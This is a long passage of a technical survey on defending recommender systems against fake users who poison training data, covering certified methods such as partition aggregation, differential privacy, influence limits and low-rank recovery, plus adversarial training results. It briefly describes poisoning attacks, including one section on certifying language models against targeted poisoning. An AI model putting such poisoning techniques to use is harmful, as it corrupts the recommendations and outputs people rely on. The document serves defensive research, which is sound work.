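A recommender could assign users to groups by hashing their account numbers. The closest published method is for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a server. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) splits the devices into groups, trains one model per group and takes a majority vote, but it certifies only a single label. There seems to be no published version for top-N lists, so the one below is derived from Levine and Feizi's argument.

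To make recommendations for user u, the platform hashes all accounts into k groups and adds u's own row to every group, so that all k models can vote on u's recommendations. This doesn't weaken the proof, because the attacker cannot change that row. Chen and colleagues' 2020 framework for classifiers similarly adds examples known to be clean to every random sample.

With an item-based recommender, the platform can compute one similarity table per group and apply it to u's own ratings. BPR is harder, since training k new models for every user would take far too much computation. The platform could instead keep each group's item vectors and fit only a vector for u.

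Suppose there are e fake users. They spoil at most e groups, so a protected item loses at most e votes, and any c rivals together gain at most N′ × e. By the same reasoning as for PORE, at least r protected items stay on the list if, for some c from 1 to N − r + 1,

v_r − e > (V_c + N′ × e) / c.

Here v_r is the number of votes for the r-th strongest protected item, and V_c is the total number of votes for the c weakest of the N − r + 1 strongest rivals.

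Suppose k = 100, N = 10, N′ = 1 and r = 1. A film has 60 votes, and ten rivals share the other 40. With 50 fake users, the film keeps at least 10 votes, and the ten rivals have at most 90 in total, an average of 9 each. At least one rival must have fewer votes than the film, so the film stays on the list. With 51 fake users, the film could fall to 9 votes and the rivals could average 9.1.

This condition is too strict when several protected items share the votes, because it subtracts all e votes from each of them. With N′ = 1, a spoiled model can take away only one vote in total. The left side can therefore also be (S_d − N′ × e)/d, where S_d is the total number of votes for d protected items, counting down from the r-th strongest. This second joint bound would not improve PORE.

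The next table compares hashing with PORE on MovieLens-1M, each with about 60 users per model. The numbers are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that ten protected films share all of a user's votes equally, with N = 10 and N′ = 1.

| Films certified | Fake users, 100 hashed groups | Fake users, PORE with 100,000 models | Fake users, PORE with exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
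| 10 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 29 | 13 | 48 |
| 1 | 49 | 21 | 71 |

Random samples would give a stronger guarantee than hashing if computation were unlimited, because the attacker cannot choose which votes to spoil. With 100,000 models, however, sampling error makes their guarantee weaker. Hashing also requires far less computation. Its 100 groups together contain each user once, so training on them processes about as much data as training one ordinary recommender, while PORE processes almost 1,000 times as much at this sample size.

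Hashing account numbers also means that only one group's model needs retraining when a user adds a rating. Unlike PORE's certificate, this one covers an attacker who takes over genuine accounts. Each takeover changes one group and counts as one fake user, unless the account is u's own, whose ratings every model uses.

### Whether 60 users are enough

The table assumes that the models agree, and nobody seems to have tested whether they do when each is trained on only 60 users. On MovieLens-1M, 60 average users have submitted about 10,000 ratings for 3,952 films, or two to three per film. Many pairs of films would have no rater in common, so an item-based model would often have little data for comparing films.

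Using more groups raises the highest possible guarantee but can lower the actual one. In Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 results, individual models were right 56% of the time with 50 groups of 1,000 images, but 23% of the time with 1,000 groups of 50. With the smaller groups, even the vote was right for only 45% of images.

A larger platform can use larger groups, but this lowers the percentage of fake users it can withstand. Even if all k models vote for one film in a list of ten, the film's place is guaranteed only against fewer than 10k/11 fake users. To withstand 1% fake users, each group can therefore contain at most about 90 people, compared with about 240 per sample for PORE with exact probabilities.

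*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) offers a refinement that uses each training example in several models. A bad example then spoils several models, but two bad examples may spoil some of the same ones, and the proof uses this overlap.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs m clean examples to predict correctly, a dataset of n examples can withstand only on the order of n/m bad ones. If so, partition aggregation with the most efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The conjecture is about classification, but if it also held for recommenders, the number of real users needed to make good recommendations would limit how many fake users a system could withstand.

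Models agree more if they share data that the attacker cannot change. In a variant for attacks that only change labels, Levine and Feizi let every model use all the CIFAR-10 images without their labels. With 1,000 groups, the accuracy of individual models rose from 23% to 76%, and half of the test images were still classified correctly despite 392 changed labels.

A recommender could give every model its own film descriptions, or the ratings of verified users. With 1,000 verified users on MovieLens-1M, each of 100 models would learn from those users and about 50 others. The models would probably recommend the same films much more often, but mostly films that the verified users like.

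How users are grouped also matters. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning in which devices hold very different data, such as images of different classes. Random grouping then gives unstable guarantees, because some groups contain too little variety. Mixing devices with different data in each group let the system withstand nearly twice as many malicious devices.

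A recommender has the same problem if a group of 60 happens to contain few people who like horror films. But Nakada and colleagues assign groups using updates from all devices, including malicious ones. A malicious device could therefore move honest devices between groups and change several models, whereas the certificate holds only if it can change just one. A platform would have to assign users to groups in a way that new accounts cannot influence.

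### One attack on all users at once

The conditions above consider each user separately. A collective certificate, which finds the worst single attack on everyone, could guarantee more.

Suppose there are five groups and each user sees one recommendation. A tick means the group's model votes for the user's protected film, and a dash means it votes for a rival.

| User | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
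|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| B | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |

Each film leads by three votes to two, so one fake user in the right group can remove it. Certifying each user separately therefore guarantees nothing for any of them. But a fake user in group 3 affects only A and B, one in group 1 or 2 affects only A and C, one in group 4 affects only B and C, and one in group 5 affects only B. At least one film always survives, so average certified precision is at least 1/3 instead of zero, although the certificate does not identify which user keeps their film.

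Chen and colleagues measured smaller gains for image classifiers than the one in this example. On CIFAR-10 with 50 hashed groups, their collective certificate raised certified accuracy against five inserted images from 58.6% to 61.5%. On two simpler datasets, the gain generally shrank as the number of bad examples grew, because an attacker with more choices can more easily harm many predictions at once.

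For ranking, the optimisation would have to track each user's whole list, not just whether one label changes. Even with ten labels and 10,000 test images, Chen and colleagues could not solve the exact problem in the time they allowed. MovieLens-1M has 3,952 films, but with 100 groups and N′ = 1, any one user's models can vote for at most 100 of them. The films without votes are interchangeable, which would make the problem much smaller.

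Approximate solutions can also lose some of the benefit of certifying predictions collectively. When Lai and colleagues certified predictions on the Citeseer graph against 20 injected nodes, their collective method guaranteed 97% of predictions in one setting, while certifying each node separately guaranteed all of them. Against 50 nodes, the collective method guaranteed 93% and separate certification guaranteed none. They suggest computing both certificates, which requires only one set of votes.

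### Partition aggregation against promotion

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts partition aggregation to targeted attacks on language models. Its method, targeted partition aggregation, calculates how many training examples an attacker must change to make a chosen word or phrase win the vote. The attack that needs the fewest changes takes votes from whichever options are ahead and gives them to the target.

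They tested it on a model that chooses which software tool to call, with 50,000 training examples split into 500 groups. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to produce a different valid tool call. This is almost the highest guarantee possible with 500 groups.

In a recommender, the promoted item doesn't have to win, only to reach the top N. As with PORE, the protected set can be every item except the target. With r = N, the ranking condition becomes

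v_N − e > v_t + e,

where v_N is the N-th highest vote count among the other items and v_t is the target's. With 100 groups and N′ = 10, ten films could each have up to 100 votes. An unrated target would then stay off the list despite 49 fake users, whereas PORE's best case on MovieLens-1M with s = 500 was eight.

Again, the difficulty is getting the models to agree. Ghitu and Wicker's groups contained only 100 examples each, but every model started from the same pretrained language model. Recommenders trained from scratch on 60 users lack that shared starting point. Ghitu and Wicker also report that querying 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per response. This delay matters less for a recommender, which can compute its votes in advance.

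They also give a collective version, but its printed formula appears to contain an error. The formula lets the attacker change only models that already vote for the target, but an attacker needs to change the ones that don't. With 20 groups and nine changed examples, the collective version raised the share of protected first words from 26% to 95.5% for one language model. If the experiments used the printed formula, the 95.5% figure is not a valid guarantee.

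### Following an attack through training

All these voting methods assume that one fake user completely controls a model. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates how far bad data can move the model's parameters. This method needs only one model and works for any model trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on small batches of data.

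At each training step, the method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. It works out the largest and smallest adjustments that any permitted attack could cause, given that the parameters may already be anywhere within their limits, and widens the limits to match. If the attacker can add arbitrary data, training must also clip each example's gradient (cap its size), because otherwise one example could move the parameters any distance.

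Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on a model that detects abnormalities in retinal scans. They fine-tuned it on a new disease, with batches of 6,000 images. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning as long as fewer than about 600 images per batch could have wrong labels. Computing the limits typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

For a recommender, the final step would be to compare the films' score limits. A protected film is certain to stay on the list if fewer than N other films have an upper limit at or above its lower limit, and r is at least the number of protected films that meet this condition. A promoted film is certain to stay off the list if at least N other films have lower limits above its upper limit.

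BPR uses gradient descent, but the way it is usually trained would make the limits very wide. The method counts bad examples per batch, while a certificate for a recommender must be based on the number of fake users. On MovieLens-100k, a fake user who rates half of the 1,682 films creates 707,281 comparisons between a rated and an unrated film. BPR also normally updates its vectors after each comparison, so a single bad comparison can fill a batch. To narrow the limits, the platform would have to train on large batches of users and clip each user's total contribution.

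Even then, the limits might be too wide to separate thousands of films. They widen with every training step. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees often require larger batches or less training than usual, and that the guarantees are weaker with many classes. On MNIST with changed labels, their method never did better than partition aggregation, although partition aggregation used 3,000 models.

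The two approaches could work together, as Sosnin and colleagues suggest in their later paper on abstract gradient training. A platform could hash users into groups and calculate limits on the parameters of each group's model. If the limits show that one fake user cannot change a model's vote for user u, the attacker needs at least two fake users in that group to change it. This would use knowledge of the base algorithm, which PORE's proof ignores.

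### Combining several kinds of noise

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* extends random sampling by adding noise to the sampled data. An f-divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. The method bounds the divergence between the distributions of random training sets drawn from clean and poisoned data, then finds the worst change in the vote that this bound allows.

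In one test, classifiers had to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s after an attacker had slightly altered some training images and the test image. With 2% of the training images altered, the method guaranteed more than 45% accuracy. An earlier method that added noise without sampling gave no guarantee once more than 0.5% of the training images were altered.

In this framework, the attacker can replace training examples but not add any, whereas fake users are added to the data. A platform might handle this by reserving e blank rows in the rating matrix, so that each fake user replaces a blank row. The proof would also need a new final step, because the current one compares only the winning label, the runner-up and everything else.

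More importantly, the extra noise helps only if the attacker's changes are small. On MNIST, the advantage over plain sampling almost disappeared when the permitted change to each image doubled from 1 to 2 on the paper's scale. A fake user can submit any ratings, so a guarantee that covers only small changes to them would give little protection. Zhang and colleagues also point out in their survey that recommender data are hard to smooth with noise because they are discrete, such as whether or not a user clicked on an item.

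### Guarantees from privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from an algorithm's output, and also how much one person can change that output. An algorithm has user-level differential privacy with parameters ε and δ if adding or removing all of one user's data changes the probability of any outcome from p to at most exp(ε)p + δ. Training usually achieves this by clipping each user's contribution and adding noise.

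For e users, the factor grows to exp(eε), and the additional term becomes δ × (exp(eε) − 1)/(exp(ε) − 1). *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses these limits to calculate how many malicious users a classifier's prediction can withstand.

Differential privacy carries over to ranking more easily than the other approaches. Suppose the platform trains its item vectors with ε-differential privacy (δ = 0), then combines them with each person's own ratings to make that person's list. For any set of protected items, the expected number on the list with e fake users is at least exp(−eε) times the expected number without them. The same factor applies to precision averaged over all genuine users, so the guarantee covers them as a group. Both guarantees hold on average over the random noise in training, and a single training run could do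 worse.

Differential privacy also limits how much fake users can promote an item. With ε = 0.1, ten fake users can raise a film's chance of appearing on someone's list from 0.1% to at most 0.27%.

ε has to be very small for this guarantee to be useful. An ordinary item-based recommender has a precision of 0.27 on MovieLens-1M. If a private recommender could match it with ε = 0.1, the guaranteed average precision would be 0.10 against ten fake users but only 0.0007 against 60, or 1% of users. Keeping half of the precision against 60 would require an ε of about 0.012. That much privacy needs a lot of noise, which would probably make the recommendations much worse with only 6,040 users.

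## Guarantees from limited influence and from low-rank structure

PORE was the first method to prove that items stay in a top-N list, but researchers had been proving other guarantees for recommenders with fake users since 2007. Some limit the total harm that fake accounts can do to one person over time, or the average error they can cause in predicted ratings. Others give conditions under which a platform can recover every genuine user's missing ratings exactly. Several of these guarantees allow for far more fake users than PORE's, but most do not protect any particular list.

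### Influence that raters have to earn

A fake user does harm by moving predictions away from what a person would like, so a platform can reduce the harm by limiting how far each rater can move predictions. Resnick and Sami (2008) summarise their 2007 algorithm for doing this, the influence limiter, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*.

For each person who receives recommendations, the algorithm keeps a balance for every other rater. When one of those raters rates a film, the prediction of how the person will rate it changes. If the person later rates the film too, the algorithm adds any improvement in the prediction to the rater's balance and subtracts any harm. It limits how far the rater's next rating can move a prediction, so that the resulting harm can't exceed the balance.

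Each account starts with a balance of c/e, where e is the number of fake users the platform wants to withstand and c is the total harm it will accept. No account can do more than c/e of harm beyond the good it has already done, so e fake users can do at most c in total. This guarantee requires mild technical assumptions about the attack, but none about how many raters are honest.

Suppose c = 1 and e = 100, so each account starts with 0.01. Each prediction is the probability that the person will like a film, and the error is the distance between the prediction and the outcome (1 for liked, 0 for disliked). A new rater rates seven films that the person turns out to like. Each prediction is at 0.50, and the rater wants to raise it to 1.

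| Film | Balance before | Prediction after the rating | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.14 |

The balance doubles with each useful rating, and by the seventh film the rater has full influence.

A fake user can earn influence in the same way. After six useful ratings, the account has an influence of 0.64, enough to raise the prediction for a bad product from 0.30 to 0.94. The account has then done 0.63 of good and 0.64 of harm, so the net harm is 0.01, equal to the influence it started with.

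This protection requires the platform to partly ignore honest newcomers' first ratings too. In the example it limits the first six, and it would have to limit the first 19 to withstand a million fake users instead of 100. Resnick and Sami proved that the extra error from limiting an honest rater, added up over all the items that person rates, grows at most in proportion to log(e/c).

They also proved that no algorithm can avoid this loss. Any recommender with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information proportional to log(e/c) from every honest rater. The proof uses fake users who rate at random. It takes many ratings to tell a random rater from an informed one, and until then the platform has to limit the influence of both. To withstand an unlimited number of fake users, a platform would have to ignore every rater.

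A logarithmic loss is small compared with PORE's, whose guarantee on MovieLens-100k disappears at eleven fake users. But a limit on total harm does not prevent changes to a top-N list. A product whose prediction jumps from 0.30 to 0.94 would probably move to the top of the list, and the guarantee allows this because the account did some good beforehand. 100 new accounts with no history could also together raise one film's prediction by a point. Setting c to 0.05 would prevent that, but it would limit about four more ratings per honest rater and would not stop accounts that had already earned influence.

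The limit also covers only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction for the item rated. A fake rating can have later effects, for example by changing how similar two films appear to be. Resnick and Sami leave these effects to future work and warn that an attacker who knows the recommender's algorithm can easily anticipate them.

### Trust only for votes that help

Fake users may also be able to earn influence too cheaply. If early voters get most of the credit, they can rush to vote for an item that is bound to become popular. Their votes are correct but useless, because honest users would have supplied the same information soon afterwards. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009), in *DSybil*, make this objection and propose an algorithm that avoids it. (A "sybil" is another name for a fake account.)

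DSybil recommends things that are either good or bad, such as news stories or downloads. For each person, it keeps a trust score for every other account, starting at zero, and follows these rules:

1. If the combined trust of an item's voters reaches a threshold, recommend that item. If several items qualify, any of them will do. If none does, recommend one at random.
2. If an item below the threshold turns out to be good, divide a fixed amount of trust among its voters who have none, then double the trust of everyone who voted for it.
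3. If an item turns out to be bad, halve the trust of everyone who voted for it.
4. If an item above the threshold turns out to be good, change nothing.

The last rule deals with correct but useless votes. When trusted accounts already support an item, the person receiving recommendations has enough help, so fake users gain nothing by supporting it too.

Yu and colleagues measure loss by the number of bad items the person consumes. With their default settings, the expected loss under any attack is at most

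(1 + 2p)/(p × f) × D × log₂(4(W + M)),

with the logarithm rounded up. Here p is the smallest share of good items among those on offer, and M and W are the largest numbers of fake and honest votes on any one item. D is the number of like-minded honest users it takes to cover a fraction f of the good items with their votes. With p = 0.5, f = 0.6 and D = 5, doubling the number of fake voters adds about 33 bad items at most over the person's whole time on the platform. Yu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than a loss proportional to D × log M when p is fixed.

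There can be any number of fake users over time, as long as at most M of them vote on any one item. This does not contradict Resnick and Sami's result, because the loss still grows without limit as M grows.

The bound is useful only if D is small, which requires a few very active users with the right taste. Yu and colleagues checked this on a year of data from the news site Digg, with 496,622 users and 36,103 stories. Even if only 1% of users shared a person's taste, fewer than five of them were enough to cover 60% of the stories. If everyone had voted equally often, it would have taken about 240 users. The data did not show which users shared a taste, so Yu and colleagues picked the 1% at random. Real users with similar tastes may vote for many of the same stories, in which case they would cover fewer stories overall.

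The bound also gives a worst case for someone who reads 20 stories a day when half of those on offer are bad. With ten billion fake votes on a story, compared with an average of 1,239 genuine ones, at most about 12% of the stories read would be bad. If the attack started after the person had used the system for a month, the limit would fall to about 4%. In a test without any attack, 1.3% of the stories read were bad.

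An average of 12% is 2.4 bad stories out of 20 a day, but the bound limits only the total over the year, so all 20 could be bad on the day an attacker cared about most. DSybil can recommend several items at once, but it may choose any that reach the threshold, so there is no fixed top-N list to protect. It also needs every item to be either good or bad, and Yu and colleagues say it cannot yet handle sites like Netflix or Amazon, where people expect finer distinctions.

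*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) extends limited-damage guarantees to communities whose members decide whether to interact with each other. The worst-case loss per user does not depend on the number of users, and the guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. However, it applies to decisions about interacting with other users, not to item rankings.

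### Prediction errors that shrink with a longer history

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, asked which recommenders are robust without additions such as influence limits and trust scores. Their main theorem covers what they call linear algorithms. Such an algorithm learns a probability distribution over complete sets of ratings. The distribution it learns from two groups of users together is the weighted average of the distributions it would learn from each group alone.

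Let φ be the share of users in the training data who are fake, and let k be the number of items a person has rated. For each of these items, the algorithm predicts the person's rating from the ratings given before it. The distortion of a prediction is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the prediction without fake users and the prediction with them. The theorem states that

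average distortion over the k predictions ≤ (1/k) × ln(1/(1 − φ)).

The proof uses the fact that genuine users supply a share 1 − φ of the mixture. The mixture therefore assigns any sequence of ratings at least 1 − φ times the probability learned from genuine users alone. This limits the total distortion to ln(1/(1 − φ)) for a sequence of any length, and dividing by k gives the average.

The bound holds whatever the fake users submit, even if they work together and know all the genuine ratings. But it assumes that the ratings of the person receiving the predictions follow the distribution the algorithm would learn from genuine users alone, so someone with unusual tastes might get less protection.

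Yan and Van Roy give an example in which users rate products only "like" or "dislike" and the algorithm predicts 80% of ratings correctly without an attack. They calculate that if 10% of the data is fake, accuracy will stay at 75% or higher if each new user has to rate at least 21 products before getting recommendations. The theorem limits only the average loss over a run of about 22 predictions, so the next prediction on its own could be much worse.

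An attacker can exploit this by having each fake user copy a genuine user's ratings and add a top rating for one film. The algorithm then can't use the person's history to give genuine users more weight than fake ones. If genuine data gave the film a 30% chance of being liked, an attack that made 10% of users fake could raise that estimate to about 37%, no matter how many other films the person had rated. The distortion falls entirely on one film, so the average across all films stays small.

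The theorem gives a weak limit for a single film. Even if all the distortion falls on one prediction, 10% fake users can shift the probability of a "like" by at most 0.23, and 1% by at most 0.07. These limits are root-mean-square values over a person's possible histories, so some people could see larger shifts. The limits are also large compared with the gaps between predictions for different films. Yan and Van Roy suspect that so many films have similar predicted ratings that small changes in accuracy can noticeably affect which ones a recommender picks.

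They considered measuring top-N list quality instead, but found it hard to analyse because it is not a convex function of the predictions. They state that their results do not guarantee the ratings of any individual product.

#### Which algorithms qualify

The linear algorithms are exactly the kernel density estimators, which replace each user's ratings with a probability distribution over similar ratings and average these distributions. Yan and Van Roy prove a weaker result for algorithms that become linear as data grows, such as a version of naive Bayes, which sorts users into types. For these algorithms, the bound holds with high probability on large datasets, but only if the fake users' ratings are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The result does not cover an attacker who designs each profile individually.

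Item-based recommendation and BPR, the two algorithms used to test PORE, are not linear in this sense. Nearest-neighbour algorithms, which predict from the most similar users or items, can fail badly. In one of Yan and Van Roy's examples, all genuine users agree about every film, but each has rated only some of them. For each genuine user, the attacker adds a profile that copies the user's ratings and gives the unrated films the opposite of the rating genuine users would give. One in three of the chosen neighbours is then wrong about every second film, and a prediction that should be 1 is 2/3. The error persists however many films the person rates.

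Yan and Van Roy also tested three algorithms on Netflix users' ratings of 500 films, adding fake profiles that promoted half of the films and made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the training users. The kernel and naive Bayes algorithms stayed below the theoretical limit, while the nearest-neighbour algorithm far exceeded it. The two robust algorithms also predicted more accurately than nearest-neighbour for people who had rated many films. All three were less accurate than Netflix's own system, which Yan and Van Roy attribute to not having tuned them for accuracy.

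### Recovering the genuine ratings exactly

A platform could protect whole lists if it could work out genuine users' preferences without any influence from the fake users. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2011) prove in *Matrix completion with column manipulation* that this is possible under certain conditions. They put users in columns instead of rows, so each fake user is a column that the attacker can fill in freely.

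Their method relies on the rating matrix having low rank. A matrix has rank R if every user's complete column of ratings is a weighted combination of the same R columns, which one can think of as basic tastes. A genuine user's few known ratings then determine the weight of each taste, and so the missing ratings. Fake users' ratings generally do not fit this pattern.

The algorithm has two steps. It first discards randomly chosen ratings from any user who has rated more than a set fraction of the items, so that no account can have too much influence. It then splits the matrix into two parts, L and C, whose sum matches all the remaining ratings. Among all such splits, it minimises

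‖L‖* + λ × (sum of the lengths of C's columns),

where ‖L‖* is the sum of L's singular values, which tends to be small when L has low rank. The second term pushes most columns of C to zero. The columns that are not zero belong to the suspected fake users, and L contains the completed ratings of the genuine ones. The weight λ controls the balance between the two terms.

#### How many fake users it tolerates

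Let n be the number of genuine users, m the number of items, and p the smallest probability with which a genuine user rates any given item. The theorem makes three assumptions about genuine users:

- Their complete ratings form a matrix of rank exactly R, with no random noise.
- Each taste is spread over many users and items. A number μ measures how uneven the spread is, with 1 for a perfectly even one.
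- Which items a genuine user rates is random, with the same chance for every item.

If p is also large enough for ordinary matrix completion, the algorithm succeeds with high probability as long as the number of fake users per genuine user is at most

C₀ × p / ((μR)^1.5 × log³(m + n)),

where C₀ is a constant that the theorem does not specify. Success means that it recovers every missing rating of every genuine user exactly and identifies the fake users. It may miss a fake user whose ratings fit the genuine pattern, but such a user does not affect the result. The theorem does not restrict which items fake users rate or how, except that their ratings must not depend on which items the genuine users happened to rate. Chen, Xu and colleagues suspect that this last condition is unnecessary.

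They also prove that no algorithm, however much computing it uses, can guarantee recovery once there are 2p/(μR) fake users per genuine one. For example, an attacker could create accounts that look genuine except in their ratings of one film, and have more of them rate that film than genuine users have. It would then be impossible to tell from the data which group is real.

About 6.3% of the cells in MovieLens-100k contain a rating. If its users had ten basic tastes, evenly spread, no algorithm could tolerate more than about 12 fake users, or 1.3%. This is a rough estimate because the theorem assumes equal numbers of users and items. The algorithm provably tolerates far fewer. Without C₀, the formula gives about four fake users per million genuine ones, so the theorem probably guarantees nothing on a dataset this small.

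If its assumptions held, the guarantee would be better than PORE's in every respect. A platform that knew all the genuine ratings could compute the lists it would have shown without the attack, so r would equal N for every genuine user, and no attacker could promote or demote any item.

But real ratings do not meet the assumptions. People do not rate films at random. In MovieLens-100k, 62% of users have rated the most popular film, and fewer than 1% have rated the least popular ones. Ratings from one to five stars are also unlikely to fit a low-rank pattern exactly. With noise, the algorithm could at best recover the ratings approximately, and small errors can reorder films with similar scores.

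Standard matrix completion algorithms lack this protection. Chen, Xu and colleagues point out that a single manipulated column can make the output arbitrarily bad. *Stability of matrix factorization for collaborative filtering* (2012) finds that matrix factorisation, the kind of model that BPR usually trains, has some natural robustness but can be vulnerable to general manipulators. It leaves a version that provably handles arbitrary manipulation to future research.

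### A robust method that was tested instead

*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms, 2024) keeps the low-rank idea but gives up the proof to work with realistic ratings. Its method, Robust Discrete Matrix Completion, predicts only ratings that exist on the scale, such as whole stars. Standard methods penalise the square of each error, so a few extreme ratings can dominate the result. Robust Discrete Matrix Completion uses penalties that grow more slowly for large errors, which gives fake ratings less influence.

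The experiments used the 939 films in MovieLens-100k with at least 20 ratings. Fake users tried to demote a highly rated film by giving it one star and rated other films according to one of three standard patterns. The number of fake users was 10%, 15% or 20% of the number of people who had rated the target film, so an attack on a film with 100 ratings used 10, 15 or 20 fake users.

With the robust method, the target film's average predicted rating hardly changed in any of these tests. With two other methods, a neural network and the standard low-rank method Soft-Impute, it fell enough that the film might have reached far fewer users. Without an attack, the robust method's predictions were off by an average of about 0.73 stars, the same as standard Soft-Impute but slightly more than the 0.69 of a version of Soft-Impute that also predicts whole stars.

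Archimbaud and colleagues also examined how much it matters that people choose what to rate, by comparing 2,361 Yahoo! Music users' ratings of songs they had picked themselves with their ratings of songs assigned at random. Ratings of self-chosen songs were mostly one star or five, while very few of the assigned songs got high ratings. All the methods predicted self-chosen ratings less accurately, even though there were more of them to learn from. The exact recovery theorem assumes that users do not choose what they rate.

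These results apply to fake users who follow three known patterns. An attacker who knew how the method discounts large errors could look for ratings that it does not discount, and no theorem limits how well that would work. The tests also measured predicted ratings, not recommendation lists. When predictions are whole stars, many films will tie at five, so a platform needs another rule to choose ten of them. An attacker might be able to manipulate that rule without changing any predicted rating.

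## Robust training without a proof, compared with certificates

Most researchers who defend recommenders against fake users do as Archimbaud and colleagues did: they change how a single model learns, attack it, and report how much damage the attack did. The worst attack tried gives a lower bound on the damage that the worst possible attack could do, and a certificate gives an upper bound. Work on robust training reports only the results of such tests, and Jia and colleagues provide only the certificate for PORE.

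### Training against perturbed vectors

The most common form of robust training is adversarial collaborative filtering. It suits models like BPR, which represent every user and item as a vector of numbers. Fake users do damage by changing these vectors, so the platform trains the model to rank items correctly even if its vectors shift slightly in the most harmful direction. Xiangnan He and colleagues introduced the standard version, Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), in 2018.

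Let Θ stand for all the vectors and L(Θ) for the ordinary training loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data. APR minimises

L(Θ) + λ × (maximum of L(Θ + Δ) over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε).

Here Δ is the change to the vectors, called a perturbation, ε is its largest permitted size, and λ sets how much the second term counts. This is a min-max problem, because training minimises a loss that the perturbation maximises. With BPR, the procedure is as follows:

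1. Train the model normally for a number of epochs (passes through the data).
2. Take a comparison in which user u prefers item i to item j.
3. Find the direction in which small changes to the three vectors raise the loss fastest, and move each vector a distance ε that way.
4. Adjust the original vectors to reduce both the ordinary loss and the loss at the perturbed vectors.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other comparisons.

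Suppose the user's vector is (2, 1), the preferred film's is (1, 1) and the other film's is (1, 0). The scores are 3 and 2, so the preferred film leads by 1. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation in step 3 cuts the lead to 0.46. Step 4 then adjusts the vectors more strongly than ordinary training would, because the lead is smaller.

The platform does not need to know what an attack will look like, which is the main advantage over detectors trained on examples of fake users. But step 3 only estimates the worst perturbation from the slope of the loss, so it may miss a more harmful one.

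### Different perturbations for different users

APR uses the same ε for every user. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, argue that this protects some users too little and harms recommendations for others. They attacked recommenders trained on Gowalla, a dataset of location check-ins, and found that each attack affected only a minority of users. The set of affected users changed during training, but users with a low training loss were affected more often. A model that closely fits a user's history is also more likely to learn the false links that fake users create between that history and the promoted item.

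Their method, vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT), is meant to give these well-fitted users larger perturbations. It multiplies a common size ρ by

σ(L̄ / (L_u − L̄)),

where L_u is the user's loss, L̄ is the average loss and σ is the logistic function. As printed, the formula appears to do the opposite. A user with half the average loss gets 0.12ρ, while one with 1.5 times the average gets 0.88ρ. This may be only a printing slip. If the experiments used the formula, though, VAT's results need a different explanation from the one given.

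Much of the same team proposed a second way to choose the sizes in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024). Their method, PamaCF, uses the length of the user's vector, ‖u‖. If m is the average length over all users, the perturbation size is

ρ × σ((‖u‖ − m) / m).

A user whose vector has average length gets ρ/2, and one whose vector is twice as long gets 0.73ρ.

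### Training on simulated fake users

Adversarial poisoning training (APT), which Wu, Lian and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds fake users to the training data, whereas perturbing vectors only imitates the effect of an attack. The platform estimates how a simulated user's ratings would change the model's training error and chooses ratings that reduce it. It then trains the model on these fake users together with everyone else, so that they offset some of the attacker's influence.

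APT matches how poisoning works more closely, since the attacker and the platform both add rows to the rating matrix. But the platform has to choose its simulated users without knowing which existing rows are genuine. If the data already contain an attacker's ratings, lowering the overall training error means partly fitting those ratings.

### Results against 1% fake users

The experiments on VAT and PamaCF share their datasets, attacks and baselines, so their results are comparable. The table shows promotion attacks on Gowalla, which has 29,858 users and 40,981 places. The attackers added 1% fake users, or about 299 accounts, to promote five unpopular places. Each number is the percentage of genuine users who had a given target in their top 50 recommendations, averaged over the targets. Without an attack, this percentage was zero. The model was matrix factorisation, the usual kind of BPR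 model.

| Attack | No defence | APR | VAT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.121 | 0.070 |
| Bandwagon | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.101 | 0.064 |
| DP | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Rev | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.103 | 0.079 |

In the random attack, fake users interact with the targets and with randomly chosen places. The bandwagon attack replaces the random places with popular ones. The DP attack comes from Huang and colleagues. The Rev attack optimises the fake users' data step by step against a simulated recommender.

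PamaCF cut the success of these attacks by 47% to 90%. Against the Rev attack, about 24 people saw a given target instead of 73. APR made three of the four attacks more successful on average, although the results varied a lot between runs.

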